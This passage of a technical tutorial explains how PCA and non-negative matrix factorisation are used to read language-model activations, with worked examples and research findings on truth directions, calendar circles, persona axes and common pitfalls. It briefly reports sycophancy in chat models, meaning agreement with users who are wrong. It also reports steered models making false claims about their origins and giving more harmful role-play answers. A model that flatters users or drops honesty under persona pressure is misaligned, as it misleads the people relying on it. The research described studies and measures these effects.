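The direction separating true from false statements sometimes differed between sets. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the directions for "larger than" and "smaller than" statements were opposite, so the true statements of one set were on the same side as the false statements of the other. In the 70-billion-parameter model, both sets separated along a common direction. The directions for statements about cities and for their negations changed similarly across the layers of the 13-billion-parameter model, from opposite in early layers to perpendicular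 in middle layers and the same in later layers.

Marks and Tegmark suggest that two features are involved, truth and a close association between two words, such as "Beijing" and "China". We can write a statement as a pair of numbers, truth first and association second.

- "Beijing is in China" is $(1, 1)$, and a false statement of this kind is $(-1, -1)$. The set separates along $(1, 1)$.
- "Beijing is not in China" is $(-1, 1)$, and a true negated statement is $(1, -1)$. The set separates along $(1, -1)$.

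These directions are at right angles. They become nearly opposite if association varies much more than truth, and they nearly coincide if truth varies much more than association.

The truth direction doesn't seem to reflect only how likely the text is. For the negated city statements, truth had a correlation of −0.63 with the probability LLaMA-2-70B assigned to the text, because the model gives "France" the highest probability as the ending of "The city of Paris is not in". Classifiers trained to tell likely from unlikely text did worse than chance at telling true statements from false ones on some sets of this kind. There is also evidence that the models use the direction, but it comes from the average true vector minus the average false one, not from a principal component. Adding this difference to the 13-billion-parameter model's activations for false Spanish translations moved its answers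 85% of the way to those it gave for true ones.

In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained linear classifiers at every layer of four Llama and Gemma models newer than LLaMA-2. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a classifier trained on statements about cities was nearly perfect on other such statements from layer 4 onwards. The same classifier mislabelled nearly all negated statements in layers 4 to 10, then did well on them in the middle layers. At layer 7, a direction that reverses with negation accounted for about 38% of the variance related to truth, compared with about 10% for a direction that doesn't reverse. By layer 12, each accounted for about a third, and the direction that doesn't reverse dominated in later layers. This pattern is close to the one in the LLaMA-2 plots.

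Poulis and colleagues also found that the direction is reliable mainly for recalling facts. For arithmetic and for counting cities, truth became readable only in later layers, and classifiers trained on simple facts worked less well. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reports similar limits. Its truth directions transferred well to simple logical changes such as negation, but less well to question-answering benchmarks. PCA has probably found a truth direction for simple factual statements rather than a general lie detector.

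In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) propose that models learn to represent truth because it helps them predict text. They suggest that true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones, so distinguishing the two kinds of text helps predict what comes next. They trained a one-layer transformer on data with this property. It first memorised individual facts and only much later separated true statements from false ones along a direction in its activations.

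### Days and months on circles

A true-or-false property needs only one direction, but some properties need more. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* that language models represent the days of the week in a circle, in calendar order.

Researchers found circles in the layer 7 activations of GPT-2 small using a sparse autoencoder. They grouped the autoencoder's directions by similarity, rebuilt the activations using one group at a time, and ran PCA on the result. For one group, the second and third components showed the seven days of the week in a circle. The first component reflected how strongly the group was active, so the full shape was closer to a cone. Other groups contained circles of the twelve months and of the years of the 20th century.

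A circle has consequences for how we read the components. Place seven days evenly on a circle of radius 1, with day $t$ at

$$\big(\cos(2\pi t/7),\ \sin(2\pi t/7)\big)$$

The variance along both axes is 1/2 and the covariance is zero, so the variance is 1/2 in every direction in the plane. The two eigenvalues are equal, and any two perpendicular directions in the plane fit equally well. PCA can find the plane, but the two components it returns are arbitrary, or depend on small irregularities in the data. Someone who interpreted one component alone might conclude that it contrasts Monday with Thursday and Friday, and miss the circle.

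Engels and colleagues then tested larger models on questions such as "What day is two days from Monday?" Mistral 7B correctly answered 31 of the 49 questions about days and 125 of the 144 about months, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. In both models, the vectors at the day or month token formed circles on the first two principal components in many layers. When the researchers moved a vector to another day's place on the circle and replaced the rest of the vector with an average, the answer changed accordingly. In early layers, this worked almost as well as copying the whole vector from a question about the other day. GPT-2 also has the circles, but it correctly answered only 8 of the day questions and 10 of the month questions, so having a circle is not enough to do the arithmetic.

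Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that Llama 3.1 8B answers questions about months by adding ordinary numbers, rather than by moving around a circle. To find the month six months after August, it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. The addition happens in the MLP block of layer 18, mainly in 28 neurons that also add ordinary numbers. When the researchers copied the relevant part of the activations from a month question into an ordinary addition problem, the model gave the expected sum, or that sum plus 100, more than 60% of the time. A circle for the answer appeared reliably only in layers 22 to 25, after the model had done the sum.

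Engels and colleagues found that "very late on Monday" was a little closer to Tuesday than "very early on Monday", which suggests a continuous circle of time in which the gaps between days have meaning. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested this in Llama 3.1 8B with sentences of the form "It was [time] on [day]", covering 22 hours and all seven days. The first component almost entirely reflected the time of day, and the circle of days was on the second and third. The time of day shifted a day's position on the circle by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of about the same size.

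Gupta and colleagues also moved the activations around the circle while the model predicted an hour, as in "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". This had almost no effect on the predicted hour. Moving them the same distance off the circle, along the direction that separates late from early, changed it by one to two hours. They conclude that the model has seven separate states that happen to lie on a circle. A smooth curve drawn through the points of a PCA plot is therefore a guess about the gaps between them.

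### The Assistant Axis

The statements and days above were small, tidy sets with known answers. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) used PCA in a more exploratory way to find out how the characters a chat model can play differ.

Lu and colleagues had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B answer the same 240 questions in each of 275 roles, including "consultant", "ghost" and "hive", with five different instructions per role. A language model judged how fully each response was in character, and they discarded responses that were not. They then averaged the middle layer's residual stream over all tokens of the remaining responses. This produced 377 to 463 role vectors per model, since many roles had one vector for full role-play and another for partial role-play.

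Explaining 70% of the variance took 4 to 19 components, depending on the model. That is very few for vectors with thousands of entries, but averaging over hundreds of responses removes most of the variation due to the topics of individual responses. The components explained only 19% to 34% of the variance in a sample of 18,777 ordinary chat responses.

The table gives three of the five most extreme roles at each end of the first three components.

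| Component | Gemma 2 27B | Qwen 3 32B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, one end | bohemian, trickster, bard | bohemian, wanderer, trickster | ghost, hermit, wraith |
| 1, other end | engineer, analyst, researcher | evaluator, examiner, reviewer | interpreter, tutor, evaluator |
| 2, one end | chef, bartender, playwright | swarm, hive, crystalline | avatar, swarm, hive |
| 2, other end | synthesizer, theorist, perfectionist | procrastinator, amateur, teenager | teenager, amateur, fool |
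| 3, one end | archaeologist, collector, composer | caregiver, counselor, empath | idealist, survivor, blogger |
| 3, other end | teacher, tutor, instructor | hacker, spy, saboteur | robot, mathematician, virus |

The first component is much the same in all three models. The correlation between the roles' positions on it was above 0.92 for every pair of models. For the second component, the correlation was 0.89 between Qwen and Llama but below 0.61 for pairs that included Gemma. The third components differed even more.

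The roles at one end of the first component resemble the helpful assistant these models play by default. To check this interpretation, Lu and colleagues projected the default assistant's activations onto the components. On a scale where each component's two most extreme roles are 0 and 1, the assistant was within 0.03 of one end of the first component and at least 0.27 from either end of each of the next nine. This is good evidence for the interpretation because they had not used the default assistant to name the component.

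Lu and colleagues define the Assistant Axis as the average activation of the default assistant minus the average of the fully played roles, rather than as the first component. In the middle layer, the axis had a cosine similarity above 0.71 with the first component in every model. Two random directions in such a high-dimensional space would have a similarity close to zero, but 0.71 still allows an angle of about 45 degrees. They recommend the difference of averages for other models, because the first component may not represent the assistant in those models. *Many Are My Names* (2026), which studies the same question with sparse autoencoders, also uses a difference of averages.

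Adding the axis to the activations changed the models' behaviour in the expected way. Qwen claimed to have been born in São Paulo when it was pushed away from the assistant and asked about its origins. Pushing the models towards the assistant made them give fewer harmful answers to prompts that asked them to play a harmful character. The first component worked about as well as the difference of averages in these experiments.

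Whether we find an axis like this depends on which vectors we collect. When Lu and colleagues repeated the process with 240 character traits, the first component again separated assistant-like traits ("methodical", "calm") from unassistant-like ones ("flippant", "bitter"). *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (2026) applies PCA to 385 directions that each represent a pair of traits. The first component was about intellect and competence and explained 37% of the variance, and the second was about warmth and explained 22%. These results are compatible, but neither first component is the single main axis of personality in language models.

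### How to give a component a meaning

A component is a list of $d$ numbers, and people most often interpret it by reading the inputs with the highest and lowest scores, as Lu and colleagues did with their roles. Reading both ends matters because a component is a contrast. Its sign is arbitrary, because if $\mathbf{v}$ is an eigenvector, so is $-\mathbf{v}$, and the positive end may differ between two runs of the same software. The names people give components are often uncertain. Lu and colleagues put question marks after their names for the third component, such as "empathetic to blunt?". Extreme examples of a component can mislead in the same way as a neuron's top examples, and the same precautions help.

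If we have labels, we can colour the points in a plot of two components and see whether the colours separate. Marks and Tegmark recognised truth this way, and Engels and colleagues recognised the days of the week. We can also measure the share of a component's variance that lies between the averages of the labelled groups. For the first component in Gupta and colleagues' sentences, 99% of the variance was between hours. But we can only use a plot to confirm or rule out labels we thought of, and a component may also separate something nobody labelled.

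For components of the residual stream, a third option that needs no inputs is to multiply the component by the unembedding matrix $W_U$, as we did for a neuron's output weights, and read which tokens get the highest and lowest scores. Since $W_U(-\mathbf{v}) = -W_U\mathbf{v}$, one ranking covers both ends of the component. The ranking leaves out whatever later layers do with the direction, so it is more informative for late layers than for early ones.

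Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *PCA-guided Activation Scaling for Monotonic Bidirectional Control over LLM Sycophancy*, used this method on components related to sycophancy, the tendency of chat models to agree with the user even when the user is wrong. They wrote 200 pairs of multiple-choice prompts in which the user suggests an answer. Both prompts in a pair end with "Answer: (A)", but A is the user's suggestion in one prompt and the answer the model prefers when given no opinion in the other. They subtracted one prompt's activation vector from the other's in each pair and ran PCA on the 200 differences, in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B.

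Chen and colleagues then projected the top ten components of each model onto its vocabulary. One end had analytical words such as "reasoning", "rationale" and "formally". The other had words of agreement, such as "indeed", "truly" and "sure", mixed with code fragments such as "MockMvc" and ".DropDown", which have no obvious connection to sycophancy. They conclude that the components contain noise as well as sycophancy. They could still use the components to make the models more or less sycophantic, but only if they also scaled the part of the activations outside the 100 or 150 components they kept.

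We should not expect a component to capture only sycophancy, because PCA finds the directions of greatest variance, and pairs of prompts can differ in many other ways, including the content of the answer options. Centring adds to the problem by subtracting the average difference between activations on the sycophantic and honest prompts, which many steering methods use as the direction for sycophancy. The components then describe how individual pairs deviate from that average, and some of those deviations may have little to do with agreeing with the user.

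## When does PCA mislead?

Sometimes nearly all the variation PCA finds comes from something uninformative, such as a token's position in the text or the length of its vector.

### A few enormous vectors

In many language models, a few entries of the residual stream take huge values, called massive activations, at certain tokens, especially the first token of a text. These are the most extreme of the outliers discussed earlier. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) defines a model as having them if its largest activation exceeds 100 in absolute value and is at least 1,000 times the median.

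Variance depends on squared distances, so very few such tokens are enough to determine the first component. Suppose that one token in 100 is the first of its text, and that these first tokens all have the same vector, of length 50. The other vectors have a typical length of 1 and are scattered around zero. If a share $p$ of the rows sits at a vector of length $M$, those rows add this much variance along it:

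$$p(1-p)M^2 = 0.01 \times 0.99 \times 50^2 \approx 24.8$$

All the other tokens together contribute only about 1. The first component therefore explains about 96% of the variance, but it only separates the first token of each text from the rest. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) proves more generally that if one row of the activation matrix is long enough compared with all the others together, every row is a multiple of it plus a small remainder, and the leading direction points along that row.

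Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, measured how much of the variance the first principal component explained in the middle layers of ten language models, using Wikipedia text. The share was 99.9% in Qwen 2.5 7B, about 97% in GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 8B, and 70% in Gemma 2 9B.

The simplest remedy is to leave out each text's first token, as de Varda and colleagues did. In Llama 3.1 8B, this reduced the first component's share of the variance from 97% to 3%. But in Qwen 2.5 7B, the first component still explained 99.7%, presumably because other tokens have massive activations there too. We can then drop the first component and recompute the shares of the rest. The later components stay the same because they are at right angles to it. If the first explains 97% and the second 1%, the second explains a third of what is left.

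A dominant first component also makes the total variance explained a poor measure of quality. Delisle and Tan trained sparse autoencoders on Qwen 2.5 7B that explained 99.96% of the variance overall, but left 33% of the variance outside the first component unexplained. For any method that reproduces the first component almost perfectly,

$$\frac{\text{share unexplained outside the first component}}{\text{share unexplained overall}} \approx \frac{1}{1 - w_1}$$

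where $w_1$ is the first component's share of the variance. With $w_1 = 0.97$, the ratio is about 33. A PCA that keeps enough components to explain 99% of the variance in GPT-2 could therefore lose a third of everything except the massive activations.

### Differences in length

When activation vectors point in similar directions but differ in length, the first component can show mostly the difference in length. Suppose we want to find the sign of the second entry in the four vectors $(10, 1)$, $(10, -1)$, $(30, 3)$ and $(30, -3)$. The variance is 100 along the first axis and 5 along the second, so the first component explains 95% of the variance and separates the short vectors from the long ones. If we scale each vector to length 1, only two different points remain, $(0.995,\ 0.1)$ and $(0.995,\ -0.1)$. The first component then explains all the variance and separates the vectors by the sign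 of the second entry.

Lee (2026), in *When Language Describes the Impossible*, found a case where the first component mostly measured vector length. He had Gemma 3 4B classify 85 statements as coherent, contradictory, paradoxical or underdetermined, and recorded the residual stream at the last token of each prompt. At layer 12, the first component explained 92.2% of the variance and had a correlation of 0.99995 with vector length. After he scaled all the vectors to length 1, the first component explained only 26.1%. First tokens can't have caused this, since he didn't record any.

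A simple check for this problem is to correlate each component's scores with the lengths of the original vectors. Length normalisation is a reasonable remedy in a transformer because each block normalises the residual stream before reading it, and so mostly receives the vector's direction. Length can still matter, however, because a block's output changes the direction of a short vector more than that of a long one, and a feature's strength may appear partly in the length.

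### Centring and scaling

The usual preprocessing steps solve different problems, and not all of them leave PCA independent of the axes.

| Step | Problem it addresses | Same result after a rotation? | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centring | The average vector dominates | Yes | It removes the average difference when the rows are differences between paired prompts |
| Leaving out first tokens | Massive activations | Yes | Other tokens may have them too |
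| Scaling each vector to length 1 | Differences in length | Yes | It hides differences in strength |
| Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation | Coordinates with large variance dominate | No | It enlarges coordinates that hardly vary |

Centring removes the effect of a coordinate that has the same large value at every token, so an outlier coordinate affects the components only if its value varies. If we both centre and normalise lengths, we should normalise first. If we centre first, a vector close to the average becomes very short, and scaling it to length 1 exaggerates its small difference from the average.

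Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation also prevents outlier coordinates from dominating, but the components then depend on the choice of axes. That dependence is easier to justify for MLP neurons, which are separate units in the architecture, than for the residual stream.

*What Simple Readouts Miss in Continuous Language Diffusion* (Du and Ma, 2026) contains an example of the risk in the last row of the table. Du and Ma fitted a small linear correction to a text generator's output, and it failed badly when they moved from general web text to news summaries. They traced the failure to a coordinate that was nearly constant in the training data and that scaling had greatly amplified. Using one scale for all coordinates fixed the problem.

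### Small variance can matter

Even after sensible preprocessing, the directions with the most variance may not be the ones that matter most to the model. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, tested this with networks whose task they controlled completely. In the simplest experiment, a small network received 32 binary inputs and had to report two features:

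$$f_{\text{easy}} = A \qquad\qquad f_{\text{hard}} = (W + X + Y + Z) \bmod 2$$

The easy feature is the value of one input, and the hard feature is whether the sum of four others is odd. The network learned to output both with perfect accuracy on new data, and its last layer computed each as a weighted sum of the activations in the layer before. But the easy feature accounted for over 50% of the variance in those activations and the hard feature for about 5%, according to *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a later paper aimed at neuroscientists.

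On a plot of the first two components, the inputs formed two clusters that corresponded to the easy feature. The hard feature was visible only in later components. This plot alone would have made the network's computation look much simpler than it was.

The last layer can still read the hard feature with larger weights. For a feature with two equally common values, ten times less variance puts the average vectors for the two values about 3.2 times closer together, so weights about 3.2 times larger make up for the difference.

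Part of the imbalance comes from the order of learning. When Lampinen and colleagues trained the network on the hard feature first, the imbalance shrank, although the easy feature still dominated. A hard feature can also have several reasonable intermediate steps, which spread its variance over more directions. The imbalance disappeared when the researchers trained the hard feature first and also counted the variance from every pattern of its four inputs. They found similar biases in transformers and convolutional networks, but some combinations of architecture, optimiser and task reversed them. We therefore can't correct for the bias by assuming that small components always contain the difficult features.

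Du and Ma tested what a language model loses when the smaller components are missing. They used ELF, an existing text generator that turns random noise into vectors like those Google's T5 model produces for text, then decodes them into words. Each token's vector has 512 numbers. They projected the vectors onto the first principal components and then back to 512 dimensions. With 256 components, they kept 85.3% of the variance, and with 128 they kept 64.8%. In both cases, the decoder still chose mostly the same tokens. With 64 components it chose the same token 93.8% of the time, and with 32 only 47.8%.

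PCA also made the vectors less sensitive to word order. Du and Ma compared the average vector of a text with the average vector of the same text after shuffling its words. The cosine similarity was 0.777 with all 512 dimensions and 0.966 with 32 components, so the reduced vectors hardly distinguished a text from its shuffled version. This is limited evidence that PCA discards word order in particular, because the 32 components kept less than 64.8% of the variance and so lost much other information too. Projecting onto fewer components can also move all the vectors closer to the overall average, which would make any two texts look more alike. Comparing unrelated texts in the same way would show how much of the increase in similarity is specific to word order.

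When Du and Ma applied the 32-component projection at every step of generation, about 93% of the two-word sequences in the text were repetitions. The text's perplexity, measured by GPT-2 Large, was only 7.53, even though low perplexity usually indicates fluent text.

A PCA plot can also miss information that a layer contains. In Lee's plots, the four kinds of statement did not form separate clusters on the first two components at any depth he plotted. Yet at layer 18, a linear classifier distinguished coherent statements from the others with a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on the two groups) of 79%, compared with 50% for guessing. If we have labels, a classifier or a difference of averages is a better test of whether a layer contains the information.

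In *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, a preliminary single-author study, Guda (2026) measured the angle between the main directions of variance and the unembedding vector of the token a model was about to predict. In ten instruction-tuned models, this angle averaged 84 to 87 degrees across layers, depending on the set of prompts. Guda interprets this as the model keeping its prediction separate from most of its other computation.

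But chance could explain much of this result. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a random direction is typically about 89 degrees from any one axis and about 87 degrees from the space spanned by any 12 axes. At the final layer, the angles were 73 to 82 degrees, which suggests more overlap with the main directions than expected by chance. Guda has released the code for testing more models.

### Features that are not at right angles

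PCA always returns perpendicular directions, but a network's features need not be perpendicular. Suppose two features have directions 60 degrees apart, $\mathbf{u}_1 = (1,\ 0)$ and $\mathbf{u}_2 = (0.5,\ 0.87)$, and that their strengths vary independently, each with variance 1. The covariance matrix is

$$C = \mathbf{u}_1\mathbf{u}_1^\top + \mathbf{u}_2\mathbf{u}_2^\top = \begin{pmatrix} 1.25 & 0.43 \\ 0.43 & 0.75 \end{pmatrix}$$

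The covariance matrix has eigenvectors $(0.87,\ 0.5)$, with eigenvalue 1.5, and $(0.5,\ -0.87)$, with eigenvalue 0.5. The first component lies halfway between the two features and explains 75% of the variance. The second points along their difference. If the features were French text and Spanish text, the first component would look like a feature for Romance languages and the second like a contrast between French and Spanish, although the network would have neither as a feature.

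PCA still mixes the features when the angle between them is larger. For two directions at any angle $\theta$ below 90 degrees, the eigenvectors are their sum and difference, with eigenvalues $1 + \cos\theta$ and $1 - \cos\theta$. At 89 degrees, the eigenvalues are 1.017 and 0.983, but PCA mixes the features just as thoroughly. At exactly 90 degrees, the eigenvalues are equal, so PCA can return any pair of perpendicular directions in the plane they span.

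PCA does better when one feature varies much more than the other. If the first feature has variance 4 and the second has variance 1, with 60 degrees between them, the first component is only 7 degrees from the first feature. But the second component has to be perpendicular to the first, which puts it 37 degrees from the second feature. So even when the first component closely matches a feature, the later ones may not have a simple meaning.

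Superposition makes these mixtures hard to avoid, because the features are not at right angles and many of them may have similar variances. The three colour arrows from the beginning are an extreme case. If the amounts of red, green and blue vary independently and equally, the covariance matrix is

$$C = \begin{pmatrix} 1.5 & 0 \\ 0 & 1.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

The variance is the same in every direction, and the matrix contains no trace of the three colours.

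Plotting the scores on both components together, instead of interpreting each component separately, may still reveal the colour directions. If most inputs contain only one colour, the points lie along three arms, one for each colour. This only works for a few features at a time. Sparse autoencoders also rely on each input containing few features, but they can find many more directions.

Delisle and Tan found that sparse autoencoders with 64 active features per token reconstructed the variance outside the first component better than 64 principal components did, even with the best 64 chosen separately for each token. We would expect some advantage, because the autoencoders could choose from four times as many directions as the space has dimensions. They still left 12% to 33% of this variance unexplained.

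### Waves and horseshoes

PCA can also produce striking curves when the rows follow an order, such as layers or training checkpoints, even if the only structure in the data is that neighbouring rows are similar.

Up to scale, the component scores are the eigenvectors of the $n \times n$ matrix $X_cX_c^\top$, which contains the dot product of every pair of centred rows. If the similarity of two rows depends only on how far apart they are in the sequence, these eigenvectors are close to sine and cosine waves. The slowest wave usually has the largest eigenvalue, because it gives similar scores to neighbouring rows, which are the most alike.

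A random walk is a good example because it has no pattern at all. Each point is the previous one plus a random step:

$$\mathbf{x}_t = \mathbf{x}_{t-1} + \boldsymbol{\xi}_t$$

Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, proved that for a long walk in a space with many more dimensions than steps, component $k$ explains a share of

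$$\rho_k = \frac{6}{\pi^2 k^2}$$

This gives 60.8% for the first component, 15.2% for the second and 6.8% for the third. The denominator contains squares because slow waves have much larger eigenvalues than fast ones. The steps go in all directions equally, even though we would normally take such a steep decline as a sign that the data has only a few important dimensions.

The walk also looks orderly when plotted. At step $t$ of $n$, the score on component $k$ is proportional to $\cos(\pi k t/n)$. The first component therefore falls steadily from one end of the walk to the other, while the second falls and rises again. Since

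$$\cos(2\pi t/n) = 2\cos^2(\pi t/n) - 1$$

the second score is a quadratic function of the first, and the plot is a parabola, often called a horseshoe. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein simulated 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions and found an excellent match to the predicted curves.

Researchers often use PCA to plot how a network's weights change during training. For a linear model and for ResNet-50, an image classifier, the share of variance in each component resembled that of a random walk with a steady drift added.

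Each block adds a vector to the residual stream. Suppose we ran PCA on one token's residual stream in Llama 3.1 405B, with one row for each of the 126 layers. Even if the layers added unrelated vectors of similar size, we would get a smooth arc, with about 61% of the variance on the first component. So an arc like this is not evidence that the model processes the token in an organised series of stages.

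Other fields have had the same problem for longer. *Correcting Principal Component Maps for Effects of Spatial Autocorrelation* (Frichot, Schoville and colleagues, 2012) describes it in population genetics, where people who live near one another tend to be genetically similar. This similarity alone creates wave patterns on maps of the components, and these waves can be mistaken for traces of particular migrations. In neuroscience, *Why the simplest explanation isn’t always the best* (Dyer and Kording, 2023) discusses a paper by Shinn and warns that a pattern that looks simple and intuitive may be a product of what the method optimises.

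The circles of days and months are a related case. PCA will put the days on a circle if the similarity between two days depends only on how far apart they are in the week, with Sunday next to Monday, and neighbouring days are the most alike. The circle is real, but we learn little from it beyond those similarities. The evidence that some models use the circle came from Engels and colleagues' interventions, not from the plot.

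We can check a curve in a PCA plot by comparing it with PCA results from simulated data that is equally smooth but has no other structure. Shuffling the rows doesn't help, because PCA gives the same result in any row order. Shuffling each column separately destroys the smoothness as well, so almost any ordered data would look special by comparison.

A better control is to shift each column along the sequence by its own random amount, wrapping values from the end back to the start. This roughly preserves each coordinate's smoothness and breaks the relationships between coordinates, but the result depends on the choice of axes. A simulated random walk with steps of the same typical size as the data's avoids that dependence and suits data that builds up step by step. We should repeat either control many times and check whether the real data falls outside the range of results. For example, the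 real data's first component might explain 85% of the variance when the controls' first components explain about 61%.

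## What does non-negative matrix factorisation show that PCA does not?

A principal component usually has positive entries for some neurons and negative entries for others. PCA describes an input by adding some components and subtracting others, so parts of them cancel out. Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) uses only addition, describing each input as a sum of a few groups of neurons, each of which is absent or present to some degree.

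### The factorisation

NMF needs an activation matrix $X$ with no negative entries. The researcher chooses a number of factors $k$, usually much smaller than the number of neurons $d$, and looks for two smaller matrices whose product is close to $X$:

$$X \approx WF, \qquad W \geq 0, \quad F \geq 0$$

$F$ has $k$ rows and $d$ columns. Each row is a factor, a list of non-negative numbers that gives each neuron's share in the group. $W$ has $n$ rows and $k$ columns, and its entries measure how strongly each factor is present in each input. We usually choose $W$ and $F$ to minimise the sum of squared differences between $X$ and $WF$.

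Unlike PCA, NMF has no standard decomposition that gives the best answer directly. The best-known method starts from random positive numbers and repeats two multiplicative updates, which Lee and Seung introduced:

$$W \leftarrow W \odot \frac{XF^\top}{WFF^\top} \qquad\qquad F \leftarrow F \odot \frac{W^\top X}{W^\top WF}$$

The symbol $\odot$ and the fraction bars mean that we multiply and divide entry by entry. In the first update, the numerator measures how well each input matches each factor, and the denominator does the same for the current reconstruction. If the reconstruction contains too little of a factor, the ratio is above 1 and the weight grows. A positive number multiplied by a positive ratio stays positive, so no entry becomes negative. No update increases the error, but an entry that reaches exactly zero stays at zero.

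### Four inputs and three neurons

Suppose a layer has three neurons, and four inputs give the activations $(2, 1, 0)$, $(4, 2, 0)$, $(0, 0, 3)$ and $(2, 1, 3)$. Two factors reproduce this table exactly:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 & 0 \\ 4 & 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 3 \\ 2 & 1 & 3 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 3 \end{pmatrix}$$

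The first factor is a group of two neurons that are always active together, and the second factor is the third neuron alone. The last input contains both factors.

As an example of an update, suppose we already have the right factors, but the weights for the last input are 0.5 and 2. The reconstruction is then $(1,\ 0.5,\ 6)$. The dot products of the input with the two factors are 5 and 9, and those of the reconstruction are 2.5 and 18. The ratios are 2 and 0.5, and multiplying the weights by them makes both weights 1, which is correct. One step is enough here because the factors have no neurons in common, but normally it takes hundreds or thousands.

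After centring on the column means, $(2,\ 1,\ 1.5)$, PCA's first component is about $(0.66,\ 0.33,\ -0.68)$ and explains 85% of the variance.

| Input | Weight of factor 1 | Weight of factor 2 | Score on component 1 | Score on component 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1.02 | −1.10 |
| (4, 2, 0) | 2 | 0 | 2.66 | 0.42 |
| (0, 0, 3) | 0 | 1 | −2.66 | −0.42 |
| (2, 1, 3) | 1 | 1 | −1.02 | 1.10 |

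PCA's two components, together with the means, also reproduce the table exactly. But the first component contrasts the two groups, because in these inputs one tends to be low when the other is high. The last input has a negative score on that component, and we can't tell from the score that the first group is just as active there as in the first input.

Skipping the centring step wouldn't solve this. The first component would then be proportional to $(2, 1, 1)$, which mixes the two groups, and the second would need some negative entries to be at right angles to it.

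### Why parts that only add tend to be readable

Contributions from different NMF factors can't cancel, so if a neuron is at zero for some input and the reconstruction is exact, every factor that includes the neuron must have a weight of zero for that input. A typical ReLU layer has many zeros, and each one rules out some combinations. As a result, NMF tends to find small groups of neurons that are active together. *Learning the parts of objects by non-negative matrix factorization* (Lee and Seung, 1999) showed the same effect with images, which NMF splits into parts such as eyes and noses.

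NMF's factors also don't have to be at right angles. In the earlier example, PCA blended two features 60 degrees apart into their sum and difference. NMF can return the features themselves if their strengths are never negative, although it isn't guaranteed to in such a small example.

NMF's factors are easier to read than PCA's directions, but they usually reconstruct the activations less accurately. For a given number of directions, PCA without centring gives the smallest possible squared error, and NMF can at best equal it. A factor can also still have several meanings. If two things always appear together in the data, such as sand and sea, nothing in NMF's objective favours separating them.

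### What a rotation changes

A rotation can make NMF impossible. If we rotate the example by 45 degrees in the plane of the first and third neurons, $(0, 0, 3)$ becomes $(-2.12,\ 0,\ 2.12)$, which has a negative entry that no sum of non-negative factors can produce.

Even a rotation that leaves every entry non-negative can change which factors NMF allows. For example, suppose two neurons have activations $(2, 1)$ on one input and $(1, 2)$ on another. Rotating both vectors clockwise by about 27 degrees gives $(2.24,\ 0)$ and $(1.79,\ 1.34)$. Non-negative combinations of the single-neuron factors $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ reproduce these rotated inputs exactly. In the original axes, however, the second factor is $(-0.45,\ 0.89)$, which NMF does not allow because it has a negative entry.

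NMF is therefore best suited to activations where zero has a meaning and the axes are privileged, such as those after a ReLU, and is poorly suited to the residual stream.

### Neuron groups for one image

Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues made the first well-known use of NMF on a modern network in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018), which proposed new ways of displaying what an image classifier computes. They factorised one layer's activations for a single image in GoogLeNet, a convolutional network with ReLU activations. Each factor was a group of channels with one weight per image position, and these weights formed a map of where the group was active.

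The code library Lucid includes an example with a picture of a dog and a cat, where NMF reduces a layer to six groups. To estimate how much group $k$ contributes to the score $s_c$ of class $c$, the code multiplies the group's part of the activations by the gradient of the score:

$$\text{attribution}_{k,c} = \sum_{i,j} W_{ik}\,F_{kj}\,\frac{\partial s_c}{\partial X_{ij}}$$

The table gives the results, with the groups ordered from left to right by where in the image they are most active.

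| Group | Effect on "Labrador retriever" | Effect on "tiger cat" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.75 | −0.51 |
| 2 | 3.76 | −0.31 |
| 3 | −1.20 | −1.98 |
| 4 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| 5 | −0.53 | 1.18 |
| 6 | −2.12 | 0.77 |

The first two groups provide nearly all the evidence for the dog, and the last two support the cat and count against the dog. The third and fourth groups are less clear, because each pushes both classes the same way. These numbers are based on the assumption that the score changes linearly with the activations. Olah and colleagues acknowledge that many attribution methods may be unreliable, but they trust them more between nearby layers.

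NMF groups seemed to them more independent and more meaningful than groups from a factorisation without the non-negativity constraint, though they did not measure this. They also warn that groups made for one image would not work well on another, so each image needs its own. The method therefore gives a readable summary of one image, which is a weaker result than a list of the features a layer has.

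CRAFT, a method that Fel, Picard and colleagues published in 2023, extends the idea to a whole class of images, such as "chainsaw", by applying NMF to the activations for many small crops from those images. If a factor seems to mix several concepts, CRAFT applies NMF again to the relevant activations in an earlier layer.

### Coins and buzzsaws

Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding RL Vision*, used NMF to find factors that apply across a whole game. They trained a small convolutional network to play CoinRun, in which a character avoids enemies and buzzsaws to reach a coin. They ran the network on a few thousand game images and used NMF to reduce one layer's 32 channels to 16 factors. They then labelled each factor by looking at the image patches where it was most active.

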